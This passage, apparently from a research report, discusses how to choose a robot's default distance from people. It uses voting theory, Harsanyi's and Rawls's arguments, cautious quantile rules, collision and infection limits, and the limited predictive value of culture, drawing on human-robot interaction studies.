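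Majority voting fails because it can go round in a circle. Suppose three people rank the distances 60, 110 and 180 cm as follows:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 cm | 110 cm | 180 cm |
| B | 110 cm | 180 cm | 60 cm |
| C | 180 cm | 60 cm | 110 cm |

Two of the three prefer 60 to 110, two prefer 110 to 180, and two prefer 180 to 60. The majority preferences form a circle because C likes both extremes better than the middle. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the distances that way and no circle can form. The method then doesn't have to accept every possible set of rankings, as Arrow's first condition requires, and majority voting among an odd number of people satisfies his other conditions.

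People like C may exist, since someone could enjoy 60 cm for a conversation and 180 cm for being left alone, and find 110 cm awkwardly ambiguous. But comfortable distance refers to a given person in a given situation, so most such cases should disappear once the situation is fixed.

The result also depends on people deciding only one thing. Suppose three people vote on a robot's distance and speed together, and their ideal combinations form a triangle on a graph. Any combination the designer proposes lies off at least one side of the triangle. Moving it straight towards that side brings it closer to the ideals of the two people at the ends, who will outvote the third, so every proposal can be beaten. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which the mean voter's favourite can't be beaten even when there are several things to decide, but only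 if a challenger needs 64% of the vote to win.

### What 110 cm does to the example population

In the example population, the mean and median are both 110 cm. With the distance set there, the average absolute miss is 35 cm, and the root mean squared miss (the square root of the average squared miss) is the population's standard deviation, about 42 cm.

These misses are mostly in opposite directions for the two groups. The average setting crowds 16% of the group centred on 80 cm (the near group) and 84% of the group centred on 140 cm (the far group). It crowds 50% of people overall, as a setting at the median would in any population.

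Only 24% of people would get roughly the distance they want, meaning their ideal is within 15 cm of the average (between 95 and 125 cm). A 15 cm margin is reasonable because one person's stopping point varies by about that much between trials.

Suppose people within each group agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 15 cm instead of 30. Two equal bell curves merge into a single hump unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. In the original population, the means are exactly two standard deviations apart, so the combined curve has one broad, flat top. With the smaller spread, they are four standard deviations apart, so the curve has separate peaks near 80 and 140 cm. Ideal points around 110 cm are only about a quarter as common as those at either peak.

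The root mean squared miss falls to 34 cm, but the share of people within 15 cm of the average setting also falls, to 16%. The setting now crowds 98% of the far group and 2% of the near group. A designer who tracked only the root mean squared miss would conclude that the setting was working better.

A vote wouldn't reveal the problem either. If people vote for whichever distance is closer to their ideal point, 110 cm beats 80 cm by 58% to 42%, with support from almost all of the far group and a few of the near group. Yet 80 cm would put 34% of people within 15 cm of their ideal point, more than twice as many as 110 cm would, though it would also be too close for almost everyone in the far group.

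### Harsanyi's argument for adding up losses

Setting one distance for everyone treats some people badly, so using the average needs an ethical defence. The best-known defence comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that the best option for a society is the one with the highest total utility, where a person's utility is a number for how good an outcome is for them. If utility is the negative of loss, the best distance is the one with the lowest total loss, which is the mean under the squared rule and the median under the absolute rule.

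Greaves sets out the two theorems behind this claim in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The Aggregation Theorem has three assumptions. The first is that each person's ranking of options obeys expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The second is that the overall ranking of options obeys it too. The third, the Pareto principle, is that an option is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

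For the five people above, the Pareto principle alone rules out only distances below 60 cm or above 180 cm. If the value of a coin flip is the average of the values of its two outcomes, both for each person and overall, then the Pareto principle implies that overall value must be a weighted sum of individual values.

The Impartial Observer Theorem starts from a thought experiment in which you choose a robot's distance without knowing which of its users you will be, with an equal chance of being any of them. Your expected loss is then the average loss over all users, so a self-interested choice would be the distance that minimises that average. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device but thought that people in this position would protect themselves against the worst outcome. For the five people, that means 120 cm, halfway between the extremes, where nobody is more than 60 cm from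 their preferred distance. The weakness of this rule is that if the person who wanted 180 cm wanted 4 m instead, the setting would move to 230 cm for everyone.

These theorems support an average setting only if the designer also accepts that each person counts equally, that one person's discomfort can be compared with another's, and that gains to some can make up for losses to others.

### Equal weight and the persistent minority

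The Aggregation Theorem allows some people to count for more than others. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that equal weights need an extra assumption of equality there, while the Impartial Observer gets them from the equal chance of being anybody. Hardly anyone would defend giving one pedestrian's comfort twice the weight of another's, so the assumption of equal weights looks secure.

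The main objection is that the same people can lose every time even if everyone has equal weight in each decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* calls a group that always loses the vote a persistent minority. It distinguishes this from majority tyranny because the majority may want to treat the minority well but disagree with it about how.

The example population shows how group size matters. Keep the spread at 30 cm and change only the far group's share of the population:

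| Far group's share | Median | Near group crowded | Far group crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 cm | 16% | 84% |
| 30% | 95 cm | 31% | 93% |
| 10% | 84 cm | 45% | 97% |

As the far group shrinks, the setting moves away from what its members want, although every person still counts equally. Using the mean brings it only 2 or 3 cm closer to their preference. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that numbers are a form of power, so majority rule conflicts with political equality when there is a persistent minority.

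The argument that losses under majority rule even out works well for a legislature that votes on hundreds of unrelated questions, but it is weak for distance. According to the Rae-Taylor theorem, majority rule gives each person the highest expected utility if each is equally likely beforehand to prefer either of two options. With distance, the same people would usually lose, because those who want more room than average today mostly want it next month too (Hecht and colleagues cite a correlation of .65 over ten weeks). Someone with an ideal point of 160 cm would be crowded by every robot set to 110 cm.

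A better reply is that any fixed distance will be persistently wrong for some people. Raising the setting to 140 cm would relieve half of the far group but leave almost everyone in the near group with a robot that stands too far away. The objection therefore counts more against using a single distance than against setting it at the average. According to the encyclopedia's entry on democracy, the philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that a persistent minority is publicly treated as inferior, and that institutions should be designed so that no minority is persistent. If a device's settings can be adjusted, that is a reason to stop using the same distance for everybody.

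Taking turns would also spread the losses. A robot could keep 80 cm on some days and 140 cm on others, which in the example population would raise the root mean squared miss from 42 to 52 cm. On Harsanyi's assumptions, this is worse. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that giving each person a fair chance has its own value, which a sum of utilities leaves out. His objection has some force when an indivisible good must go to one person, but less here, because taking turns would give most people a bad distance about half the time.

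### Comparing one person's discomfort with another's

Being the same number of centimetres from their ideal point may bother some people more than others, and an average of ideal points doesn't reflect this. Suppose one person's ideal point is 80 cm and another's is 140 cm. Under the squared rule, the best shared distance is 110 cm with equal weights, and 120 cm if each miss is twice as bad for the second person. Under the absolute rule, every distance from 80 to 140 cm gives the same total loss with equal weights, but doubling the second person's losses makes 140 cm the best distance.

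The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that such comparisons between people have no scientific meaning, and Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that people make these comparisons all the time. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert asks which friend would enjoy it most. He argued that, in principle, a person's utility depends on their situation and on psychological characteristics that come from genes, education and experience, and that the laws connecting these are the same for everyone. We know those laws poorly, so our comparisons are often wrong, but that doesn't make them meaningless.

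He admitted that errors are most likely when we judge people from a very different culture, which is a serious problem for a distance meant to serve many countries. But refusing to compare people doesn't avoid the problem, because a designer who averages centimetres has already assumed that each centimetre matters equally to everyone.

Harsanyi measured utility by choices between gambles, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. To apply this method to distance, a researcher would ask people to choose between a certain miss of 20 cm and a coin flip between a perfect distance and a miss of 40 cm. A person with a straight-line loss would have no preference between the two. Under the squared rule, a person would choose the certain miss, because its loss is 400 and the coin flip's average loss is 800.

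The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that numbers obtained from people's choices between gambles may not measure well-being, in which case adding them up is not utilitarianism. Greaves replies that words like "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is largely about terminology. For distance, a researcher could make the disagreement more concrete by having people rate their discomfort directly, as Welsch and colleagues did, and checking whether those ratings match the same people's choices between gambles.

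Even a perfect match would not show whether being 20 cm too close is worse for one person than for another. Choices between gambles determine the shape of each person's loss function but not its size, since multiplying all of a person's losses by ten would leave their choices unchanged. Comparing losses between people requires other evidence, such as signs of distress or how often each person steps back.

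### Gains for some and losses for others

The last premise is the most disputed. Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously "the distinction between persons". It makes sense for a person to accept the pain of a dentist's visit in return for healthier teeth. When the benefit goes to somebody else, the person who is harmed gets nothing in return. This objection, known as the separateness of persons, applies well to distance. If a robot stands at 110 cm, the comfort of those who want 100 cm does not compensate a person who wants 160 cm.

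Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply for utilitarians that the people who benefit are separate persons too, each with only one life. Taxes that fund help for people in need also impose costs on some for the sake of others, and few critics reject all such taxes. Someone who adds up gains and losses can still think each loss is regrettable for the person who suffers it, even if accepting it is right on balance. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, also rejects the claim that adding up benefits across people ignores their separateness.

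The objection is most persuasive when tiny benefits to many people outweigh a terrible harm to one. In a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room. Saving him from an hour of severe pain would interrupt a football match that very many people are enjoying. Most people think Jones should be saved no matter how large the audience is.

When loss is measured in centimetres, nobody can suffer a huge loss in exchange for tiny gains to others, because moving the setting by 5 cm changes anyone's distance from their ideal by at most 5 cm. This can happen only when loss is measured as discomfort, if those 5 cm slightly please thousands of people and take one person from uneasy to panicked. Averaging people's ideal distances wouldn't show this, because the average reflects where people want the robot, not how badly they react when it is somewhere else.

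Derek Parfit, another philosopher, argued that small benefits should be allowed to add up. Suppose we think it better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of others an extra minute each. In a community of just over a million people, applying this principle once for each person gives everybody one more year, whereas choosing the extra minutes each time would have given everybody two. But the argument works because each person gets a turn at every role. With a fixed distance, the same people receive the small benefits and the same people bear the losses every time, so the argument is weakest where there is a persistent minority.

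Parfit preferred to give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. The squared rule similarly gives more weight to reducing large misses. Reducing a miss from 60 to 59 cm lowers the squared loss by 119, whereas reducing one from 10 to 9 cm lowers it by only 19. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that extra weight for the worse off still fails to respect the competing claims of separate people. A designer who agrees would have to compare individual complaints against each possible distance, which no formula for an average can do.

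### When an average is good enough

An average setting works well when ideal points are close together, when too near and too far are about equally bad, and when the sample represents the people who will live with the result. The spread matters most. The figures below assume that ideal points follow a bell curve in each group:

| Population | Root mean squared miss | Within 15 cm of the average |
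|---|---|---|
| One group, standard deviation 10 cm | 10 cm | 87% |
| One group, 25 cm (the spread found by Tootell and colleagues) | 25 cm | 45% |
| One group, 28.7 cm (Croatia in 2013) | 29 cm | 40% |
| Example population | 42 cm | 24% |
| Example population with 15 cm in each group | 34 cm | 16% |

Even in a single country, an average distance is likely to be more than 15 cm wrong for most people. If the standard deviation were 10 cm, people would differ from each other no more than one person differs from trial to trial, and personal settings would add very little, but measured populations vary more than that.

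In the example population, a random sample of about 280 people is enough to estimate the mean to within 5 cm with 95% confidence. Surveying more people would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't make the setting suit people who want a different distance.

A biased sample does more harm. If 80% of the people questioned came from the near group, the mean would be 92 cm instead of 110 cm, and the setting would crowd 95% of the far group. Pooling an international survey carries the same risk. Sorokowska and colleagues questioned 614 people in Croatia and 119 in China, so in a simple average of all their respondents, Croatia would count for five times as much as China. A designer who wants equal weight for each person has to reweight such answers to match the actual users. (The 135 cm often quoted from that survey is a worse starting point still.)

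The first check is to plot the ideal points. If the plot has two peaks or a broad flat top, the average may lie where few people want it. If the mean and the median are far apart, the distribution is skewed and the choice of loss function will matter. The second check is to count the people who feel crowded in each group separately, because 50% overall can mean 16% in one group and 84% in another.

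Once the device is in use, the designer can learn from complaints by recording who makes each one and whether it is "too near" or "too far". Roughly equal numbers of each mean that the setting is in the middle, but a badly divided population would also produce equal numbers. If the same people make the same complaint week after week, moving the setting by a few centimetres will help some of them only by making others worse off.

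## Setting one cautious distance for everybody

A default set at the average distance is too close for half of the people it serves, and the evidence suggests that being too close bothers people more than being too far away. These are both reasons to set the default longer than the average. How much longer depends on how much worse it is to be too close than too far away.

### How far above the median

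Let c be the penalty for each centimetre by which someone stands too close to a person, and f the penalty for each centimetre by which they stand too far away. These are a and b in the lopsided loss function. Let F(d) be the coverage at distance d, meaning the share of people whose ideal point is at or below d.

Suppose the designer raises d by 1 cm. Everyone who wants more room gains c, and everyone else loses f. The change is worthwhile as long as c(1 − F(d)) is larger than f·F(d), so the best distance is where the two are equal:

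F(d) = c/(c + f)

The best single distance is a quantile of people's ideal distances, meaning a distance that a given share of them do not exceed. If standing too close is as bad as standing too far away by the same amount, that share is one half and the best distance is the median. If standing too close is nine times as bad, the share is 90%. A newspaper seller deciding how many copies to buy faces the same problem, since each copy too few loses a sale and each copy too many is wasted.

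For the five people with ideal points of 60, 70, 90, 100 and 180 cm, the best distance at a ratio of 3 to 1 is 100 cm, because going further would help one person and inconvenience four. At 9 to 1, the one person's gain outweighs the four people's losses, and the best distance is 180 cm. A single person can therefore determine the cautious setting in a small group.

In the example population, the rule gives these distances:

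| Cost of crowding to cost of excess distance | Coverage | Distance | Far group crowded | Excess over the near group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 110 cm | 84% | 30 cm |
| 1.66 to 1 | 62% | 125 cm | 69% | 45 cm |
| 2.9 to 1 | 75% | 141 cm | 49% | 61 cm |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 165 cm | 20% | 85 cm |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 202 cm | 2% | 122 cm |

The ratios 1.66 and 2.9 both come from the ratings that Welsch and colleagues collected, with and without standardising the scores. That choice alone changes the best distance by 16 cm. The 9 to 1 ratio is a value judgement not based on any measurement.

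If crowding is 9 times as bad as excess distance, moving from 110 to 165 cm cuts the average loss by almost 60%, even though the average miss grows from 35 to 58 cm. But the 165 cm setting is better than the 110 cm average only when crowding is more than about 2.5 times as bad, and one of the two measured ratios is below that, so the move may do harm. A designer who is unsure of the ratio could reasonably choose a distance between 125 and 141 cm.

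### Whom the coverage leaves out

A distance of 165 cm covers 90% of people overall, but it crowds 20% of the far group and almost nobody in the near group. Covering 90% of the far group requires about 178 cm. Choosing that distance amounts to treating crowding as 19 times as bad as excess distance, and it puts the near group an average of 98 cm farther away than they prefer.

The gap between groups widens when the far group is small. If its members make up a tenth of the population, the 9 to 1 rule gives 131 cm. Overall coverage is still 90%, but 61% of the far group are crowded, though the median would crowd 97% of them. A designer who wants to protect a minority has to set a separate coverage target for that group.

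A high quantile is also harder to estimate than an average. In the example population, a sample of 280 people is enough to estimate the mean to within 5 cm, but the 90% distance only to within about 7 cm. Careless answers also distort a high quantile more. If 5% of respondents marked the far end of a 220 cm scale without thinking, the median would rise by 3 cm and the 90% distance by 12 cm.

### A coverage rule for a walking robot

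Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027), in *CALM*, derived cautious distances for a real robot from a coverage target. They seated 41 people, most of them from a university community, and had a 1.18 m tall humanoid robot walk straight towards them from 3.5 m away at 0.4 m per second. Participants pressed a mouse button when the robot reached the closest distance they still found comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four postures, and each person saw all four in both a narrow room (2.5 m wide) and a wide one (5 m).

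| Hands in front of torso | Average stopping distance, narrow room | Average stopping distance, wide room | Distance covering 80% of stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm (arms down) | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| 45 cm (arms straight out) | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

Under the quantile rule, 80% coverage means treating crowding as four times as bad as excess distance. Gao and colleagues pooled the two rooms to calculate the last column because room width had no detectable effect on where people stopped the robot. But 36 of the 41 participants felt more constrained by the robot in the narrow room, and their comfort ratings were slightly lower there. An approach can therefore become less pleasant without changing where people stop the robot.

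Stretching the robot's arms out by 45 cm added 31 to 36 cm to the average stopping distance but 59 cm to the cautious distance, the 80% boundary. The average person let the robot's hands come a little closer than its torso had, while people who wanted the most room increased their distance by more than the arms' added reach. A designer who measured the boundary with the arms down and added the average shift would get at most 124 cm, which is 23 cm too short. This pattern depends on few people, since about eight of the 41 lie beyond the boundary in any posture. The team also measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so the data can't show which part of the robot people were reacting to.

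Gao and colleagues then used a simulation with no human participants to calculate how these boundaries would limit a robot at work. The robot started with its arms straight out and had to reach 17 goals between 80 and 160 cm from a person, while keeping the predicted chance that the person would stop it at or below 20% throughout.

A robot that kept its arms out had to stop at 147 cm, so it reached only the three goals at 150, 155 and 160 cm. A robot that could lower its arms on the way reached ten goals. For the goal at 110 cm, the first robot stopped 37 cm short, and the second arrived with a predicted 8% chance that the person would stop it. The team also tried a permissive rule of 88 cm in every posture, which let the robot reach 110 cm with its arms out, but with a 36% chance that the person would intervene.

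The score of ten is partly due to a penalty the researchers set for changing posture. With the penalty, the robot lowered its arms only when this would bring it at least 26 cm closer to its goal, so it missed five goals between 125 and 145 cm that it could have reached within the 20% limit. Without the penalty, it would have reached 15 goals. The other two, at 80 and 85 cm, were too close even with the arms down.

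The exact distances are less reliable than the comparison between postures. The researchers recorded each distance after the robot had stopped completely. At 0.4 m per second, a half-second delay brings the robot 20 cm closer, so people may have wanted it to stop farther away than the recorded distances. Participants never saw the robot lower its arms in front of them, and that movement might itself alarm people. The 20% limit applies separately at each point of the approach, so the chance that someone intervenes at some point could be higher than 20%.

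The results still count against using one cautious distance for everything a robot does. Always keeping 147 cm away would suit the robot's most intrusive posture, with its arms held out, but only about 4% of people would want it to stop that far away when its arms were down. Keeping that distance with its arms down would make the robot considerably less useful.

### What people lose when the other stands too far away

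The quantile rule needs a value for f, which represents how bad excess distance is, but excess distance is less well studied than crowding. At 165 cm, the average member of the near group is 85 cm too far away, which adds about 39 points of discomfort on Welsch and colleagues' scale. Being 29 cm too close would add the same amount of discomfort for that person.

The researchers point out that a distance can be too great only for someone who wants to interact. For a delivery robot that just passes by, f may be close to zero. The formula then gives a coverage of 100%, and the robot should keep as far away as the corridor allows. A robot that answers questions or hands things over needs a shorter distance, so the same person in the same building may need different settings for the two robots.

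People do not always find a long distance unpleasant during conversation. Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *SensHRPS*, had 19 people chat for three minutes at each of four distances with Ameca, a humanoid robot 187 cm tall. Average comfort was 8.3 out of 10 at 2 m, and between 7.6 and 7.8 at 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m, so being farther away, up to 2 m, did not appear to reduce comfort. But every participant started at 2 m and moved closer, so comfort may have fallen because they were tiring of the conversation. No difference between any two distances was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

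Comfort can also conflict with how well an interaction works. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), when a robot was nearer, people felt more accompanied, saw its screen better, and asked it clearer and more direct questions. The clearer questions improved the answers from the robot's language model, but most participants found its closeness unnecessary and invasive. A designer who recorded only discomfort would move this robot back and might never notice that its answers got worse.

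Someone who stands far away may seem cold. *Virtually simulated interpersonal touch negatively affects perceived closeness and social affiliation* describes greater distance as a typical signal of avoidance or exclusion. However, evidence that people judge a distant stranger more harshly is mixed. In a 1970 experiment by Patterson and Sechrest, participants interviewed people who sat between 60 cm and 2.4 m away. Ratings of friendliness and extraversion generally fell with distance, but so did ratings of aggressiveness and dominance, and people in the nearest seat were rated somewhat lower than the trend would predict. The interviewees seemed less socially active from farther away, which differs somewhat from seeming cold.

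In *Close encounters*, Veranic, Bayliss and colleagues (2025) found that distance weakens both good and bad impressions. They projected life-size photographs of strangers onto a screen and had participants rate them from 1 m and 4 m. People who looked trustworthy from far away looked more trustworthy close up, and those who looked untrustworthy from far away looked even less trustworthy close up. The same happened for competence and dominance, and to a smaller degree for attractiveness. A friendly-looking robot may therefore lose some appeal at a cautious distance, while an unsettling one might seem less unsettling. However, photographs of people are only indirect evidence about robots, and 4 m is much farther than any default considered here.

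Hearing is probably a minor problem at these distances. In open space, sound from a small source loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a robot at 165 cm would sound about 6 decibels quieter than one at 80 cm. The robot could speak louder to compensate, but other people in a waiting room would then hear more of the conversation.

In tight spaces, keeping a long distance can stop a robot from doing its job. *RESONATE* (2026) compares several navigation programs on a real service robot and records how much time each spends in Hall's zones. The two programs that kept the most respectful distances in crowded scenes each completed a narrow turn in only one of five attempts. Programs that spent much of their time in the intimate zone in tight spaces were often among the ones people liked best. People evidently care about things other than distance, such as whether the robot gets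 out of the way.

### Two meanings of the worst case

If nobody knows the ratio of c to f, a designer can skip the estimate and design for the worst case. "Worst case" has at least two meanings, and they lead to very different distances.

Suppose ideal points can lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 220 cm. If the worst case is that somebody is crowded, only a setting of 220 cm rules it out, but that puts the robot 220 cm too far away for a person whose ideal point is 0. If the worst case is the largest miss in either direction, the best setting is the middle of the scale, 110 cm, where nobody is more than 110 cm from their ideal point. Statisticians call this second approach minimax because it minimises the maximum loss. In the example population it gives exactly the average setting, which is not what most people mean by a cautious one.

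A designer can also weight standing too close more heavily than standing too far away. If crowding is nine times as bad, the largest possible loss is smallest at the distance d where 9(220 − d) = d, which is 198 cm. If it is three times as bad, the distance is 165 cm. So the designer still has to estimate how much worse crowding is.

All three answers depend on where the scale ends. The bell curves of the example population have no upper limit, so in principle no distance protects everybody. If the paper scale ran to 300 cm, the distance that never crowds anyone would be 300 cm and the minimax distance would be 150 cm, even with the same preferences.

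A rule against crowding has another defect when used alone. Neither 220 cm nor 4 m crowds anyone on the scale, so the rule ranks them equally, although everyone would prefer 220 cm. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen made a related objection to the principle that a society should do the best it can for its worst-off members. *Original position arguments* explains that this principle can violate the strong Pareto principle by treating two options as equal when one is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The usual fix is to break ties by comparing outcomes for the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

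### Rawls's maximin and Harsanyi's reply

The idea of designing for the worst-off comes mainly from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose its principles by the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of any other option. (This is minimax, stated in gains instead of losses.)

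Rawls wrote that the rule "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists his three conditions for using it. First, people have little or no basis for estimating probabilities. Second, the guaranteed minimum is acceptable and they care relatively little about getting more. Third, every alternative has outcomes they could not accept. Rawls later described the second and third as the important ones. He had in mind people who might otherwise lose basic liberties for life, with no chance to renegotiate.

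Setting a comfortable distance does not meet these conditions. Surveys provide rough probabilities. The near group cares about having the robot closer than 220 cm. A minute spent 30 cm too close is unpleasant but tolerable for most people, who can usually step back.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that maximin lets an extreme case decide the choice, however unlikely that case is. In his example, a New Yorker can have a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin picks the dull job even if a crash is almost impossible. Applied to distance, maximin would let the one person who wants 4 m set the distance for everybody.

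Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguished maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty from maximin as a standard of fairness between people, calling them "two very different things". The Chicago example concerns a gamble by one person, so it bears only on the rule for choosing under uncertainty. Another of Harsanyi's examples bears on fairness. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover completely. The other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Giving priority to the worst-off would mean treating the patient with cancer, which Harsanyi considered plainly wrong.

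Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi replied that the example works just as well for a health service with hundreds of thousands of patients, and that no number of people could mark the point where the principles of morality change. This is a good reply if "macro" refers to the number of people, but a weaker one if Rawls meant institutions that shape a person's whole life. On that second reading, maximin doesn't apply to the distance a robot keeps from people, even if a million people use the robot.

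Harsanyi did accept maximin as a practical approximation in fields such as taxation, because it requires less detailed comparisons of people's utilities. This advantage is smaller when choosing a robot's distance, because someone must still decide whether a person whose robot stands 60 cm too close is worse off than a person whose robot stands 100 cm too far away.

Protecting the worst-off group instead of the worst-off individual avoids giving one extreme person control, and some researchers apply the same idea when training language models on several groups' preferences. This does not always favour more distance. In the example population, with crowding nine times as bad, total loss is lowest at 165 cm. At that distance the near group is worse off than the other group, because the robot is far beyond the ideal point of almost all its members. The two groups have equal average losses at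 about 155 cm, so protecting the worse-off group brings the robot about 10 cm closer.

### Collision safety and infection control

Rawls's third condition does fit a collision. A robot that runs into someone can cause an injury, which comfort elsewhere does not make up for, so a fixed minimum distance makes sense there even if most people would happily let the robot closer. The minimum depends on the machine, however, and not on anyone's ideal point. A robot moving at speed v, which takes t seconds to react and then slows down at a rate of a, needs this much room to stop:

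stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 1 m per second squared, a robot moving at 0.4 m per second needs 28 cm to stop. At 1.5 m per second it needs almost 1.9 m, which is more than most people want for comfort. A real limit would also have to allow for sensor errors and for anything the robot is carrying.

Gao and colleagues recommend treating safety as a hard limit, discomfort as a drawback to weigh against others, and the chance that someone stops the robot as a separate quantity. They note that international standards for driverless trucks and industrial robots cover hazards, separation and braking, but don't define a socially acceptable distance for a humanoid robot in a public building. Their own 80% boundaries can't replace these standards, because a person who doesn't press the button at 88 cm has shown only that they are comfortable,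 and may know nothing about the robot's brakes.

The robot should keep the longer of the safe and comfortable distances. If the safe minimum were 60 cm, the robot would stay farther away than about 13% of the example population would like. Slowing down would make the robot safer, but asking these people for permission to come closer would not. Virtual characters cannot injure anyone by walking into them, so a minimum distance in a virtual world has to rest on comfort alone, and some platforms let each user adjust it.

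Infection control differs again because people who are not present are also at risk. Two friends who are happy to talk at 50 cm can pass a virus on to their families, so their agreement isn't enough to justify that distance, as it would be if only comfort mattered. A health authority may therefore require a distance that nearly everyone finds too long. Gokmen and colleagues linked longer preferred distances to slower spread of COVID-19 across countries. But the safe distance between two people depends on the disease, the ventilation and how long they talk, so comparing national averages can't identify it. The reason for such a minimum disappears when the health risk falls, even if people have become used to more room.

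## Using a person's culture as a starting guess

Using a single distance for everybody, whether average or cautious, ignores what a designer knows about a particular person. The group-based guess uses one such fact, the person's country or other group. Its supporters see it mainly as a way to save time. Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues (2019) argue in *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* that knowing a person's culture can help a robot learn that person's habits and preferences sooner. The benefit depends on how well culture predicts what people want.

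### How much the group predicts

If everybody gets the overall average, the root mean squared miss is the square root of the total variance. If each person gets their own group's average, only the variance within groups remains. That variance equals the total variance times (1 − between-group share), so:

miss with group averages = miss with the overall average × √(1 − between-group share)

In the example population the share is one half, and its square root is about 0.71, so the root mean squared miss falls from 42 to 30 cm. The proportion of people who get a distance within 15 cm of their ideal point rises from 24% to 38%.

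Because of the square root, a small share is worth very little. The table assumes two equal groups with bell-shaped distributions and the same spread:

| Between-group share | Reduction in root mean squared miss | People who would be better off with the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 19% |
| 50% (example population) | 29% | 31% |
| 20% (rough estimate for countries) | 11% | 40% |
| 10% | 5% | 43% |

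If culture accounts for 10% of the variance in preferred distance and the spread within each culture is 30 cm, guessing from a person's culture reduces the typical error from 31.6 to 30 cm. Nobody would notice that improvement, which is far smaller than the trial-to-trial variation in one person's stopping point.

The last column counts people who differ from the rest of their group. In the example population, someone in the near group whose ideal point is 100 cm is better served by the overall average of 110 cm than by the group's 80 cm. Even when the guess helps on average, it makes things worse for almost a third of people.

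The guess also changes who gets crowded. A single average distance crowds 50% of people, mostly in the group that prefers more distance. Using each group's own average still crowds 50% overall, but affects half of each group. A cautious designer can add the same margin to both averages. If crowding is 2.9 times as bad as excess distance, the best settings are about 100 and 160 cm, and the average loss is 30% lower than with the best single distance, 141 cm.

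Research on first impressions suggests that culture may also explain little of the variation in other social judgements. *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* (Hester, Xie and Hehman, 2021) analysed ratings of 120 faces by 11,481 people in 45 countries. Each person rated the faces on one trait, such as trustworthiness or aggressiveness. Differences between individual raters accounted for about 29% of the variation, and countries and world regions for about 3%. Grouping people by language explained no more of the variation than grouping them by country or region.

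The 3% figure understates how much country matters among raters, because much of the remaining variation came from the faces and from raters' inconsistency. Country or region accounted for about 7% of the differences between raters in how high or low they rated faces in general. The raters' average age was under 23, and students around the world may resemble one another more than their parents do. Rating a face is also different from choosing how far away to stand from someone, so this is supporting evidence at best.

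### Taiwanese and Southeast Asian students

Most comparisons between cultures test people in different countries, where the room, the stranger and the local customs also differ. *Perceived Interpersonal Distances* (Chen, Lee and Rahman, 2023) instead compared 100 Taiwanese students with 100 Southeast Asian students living in Taiwan, mostly Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai. Half of each group were women.

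Participants moved a figure on a computer screen towards a photograph of a young Taiwanese man or woman, with or without a surgical mask. They stopped it just before the distance became uncomfortable. The researchers multiplied the gap on the screen by 7.2 to estimate the real-life distance.

The average distances were about 171 cm for the Taiwanese and 174 cm for the Southeast Asians, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other person's gender and whether they wore a mask mattered more. Participants kept farther from men and from people without masks. A guess based on region alone would also have missed the gender differences within each group. Taiwanese women wanted more room than Taiwanese men, while Southeast Asian men wanted more room than Southeast Asian women, though the latter difference was not statistically reliable.

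The result doesn't rule out an effect of culture on distance. Living in Taiwan may have changed the visiting students' preferences, or the groups may have been similar from the start. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation because the 2013 survey found similar distances for Indonesia (about 110 cm) and Hong Kong (about 115 cm). The people in the photographs were also foreigners to the Southeast Asians but not to the Taiwanese, which could have hidden a difference in either direction.

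A designer who used Indonesia's 2013 average would have set the distance about 60 cm too short for both groups, an error about twenty times the difference between the two groups. Chen and colleagues collected their data in mid-2022, at the height of the pandemic in Taiwan, and showed participants a video about COVID-19 beforehand. They attribute most of the increase to the pandemic, but people may also judge distance differently on a screen.

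### Two early studies of robots

In *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots* (2013), Eresha, Häring and colleagues tested whether Arabs and Germans want robots at different distances. They recruited 12 people from each group, half of them women, and used Nao, a humanoid robot 56 cm tall. Each participant placed one robot near another, then joined the two robots for an imaginary conversation.

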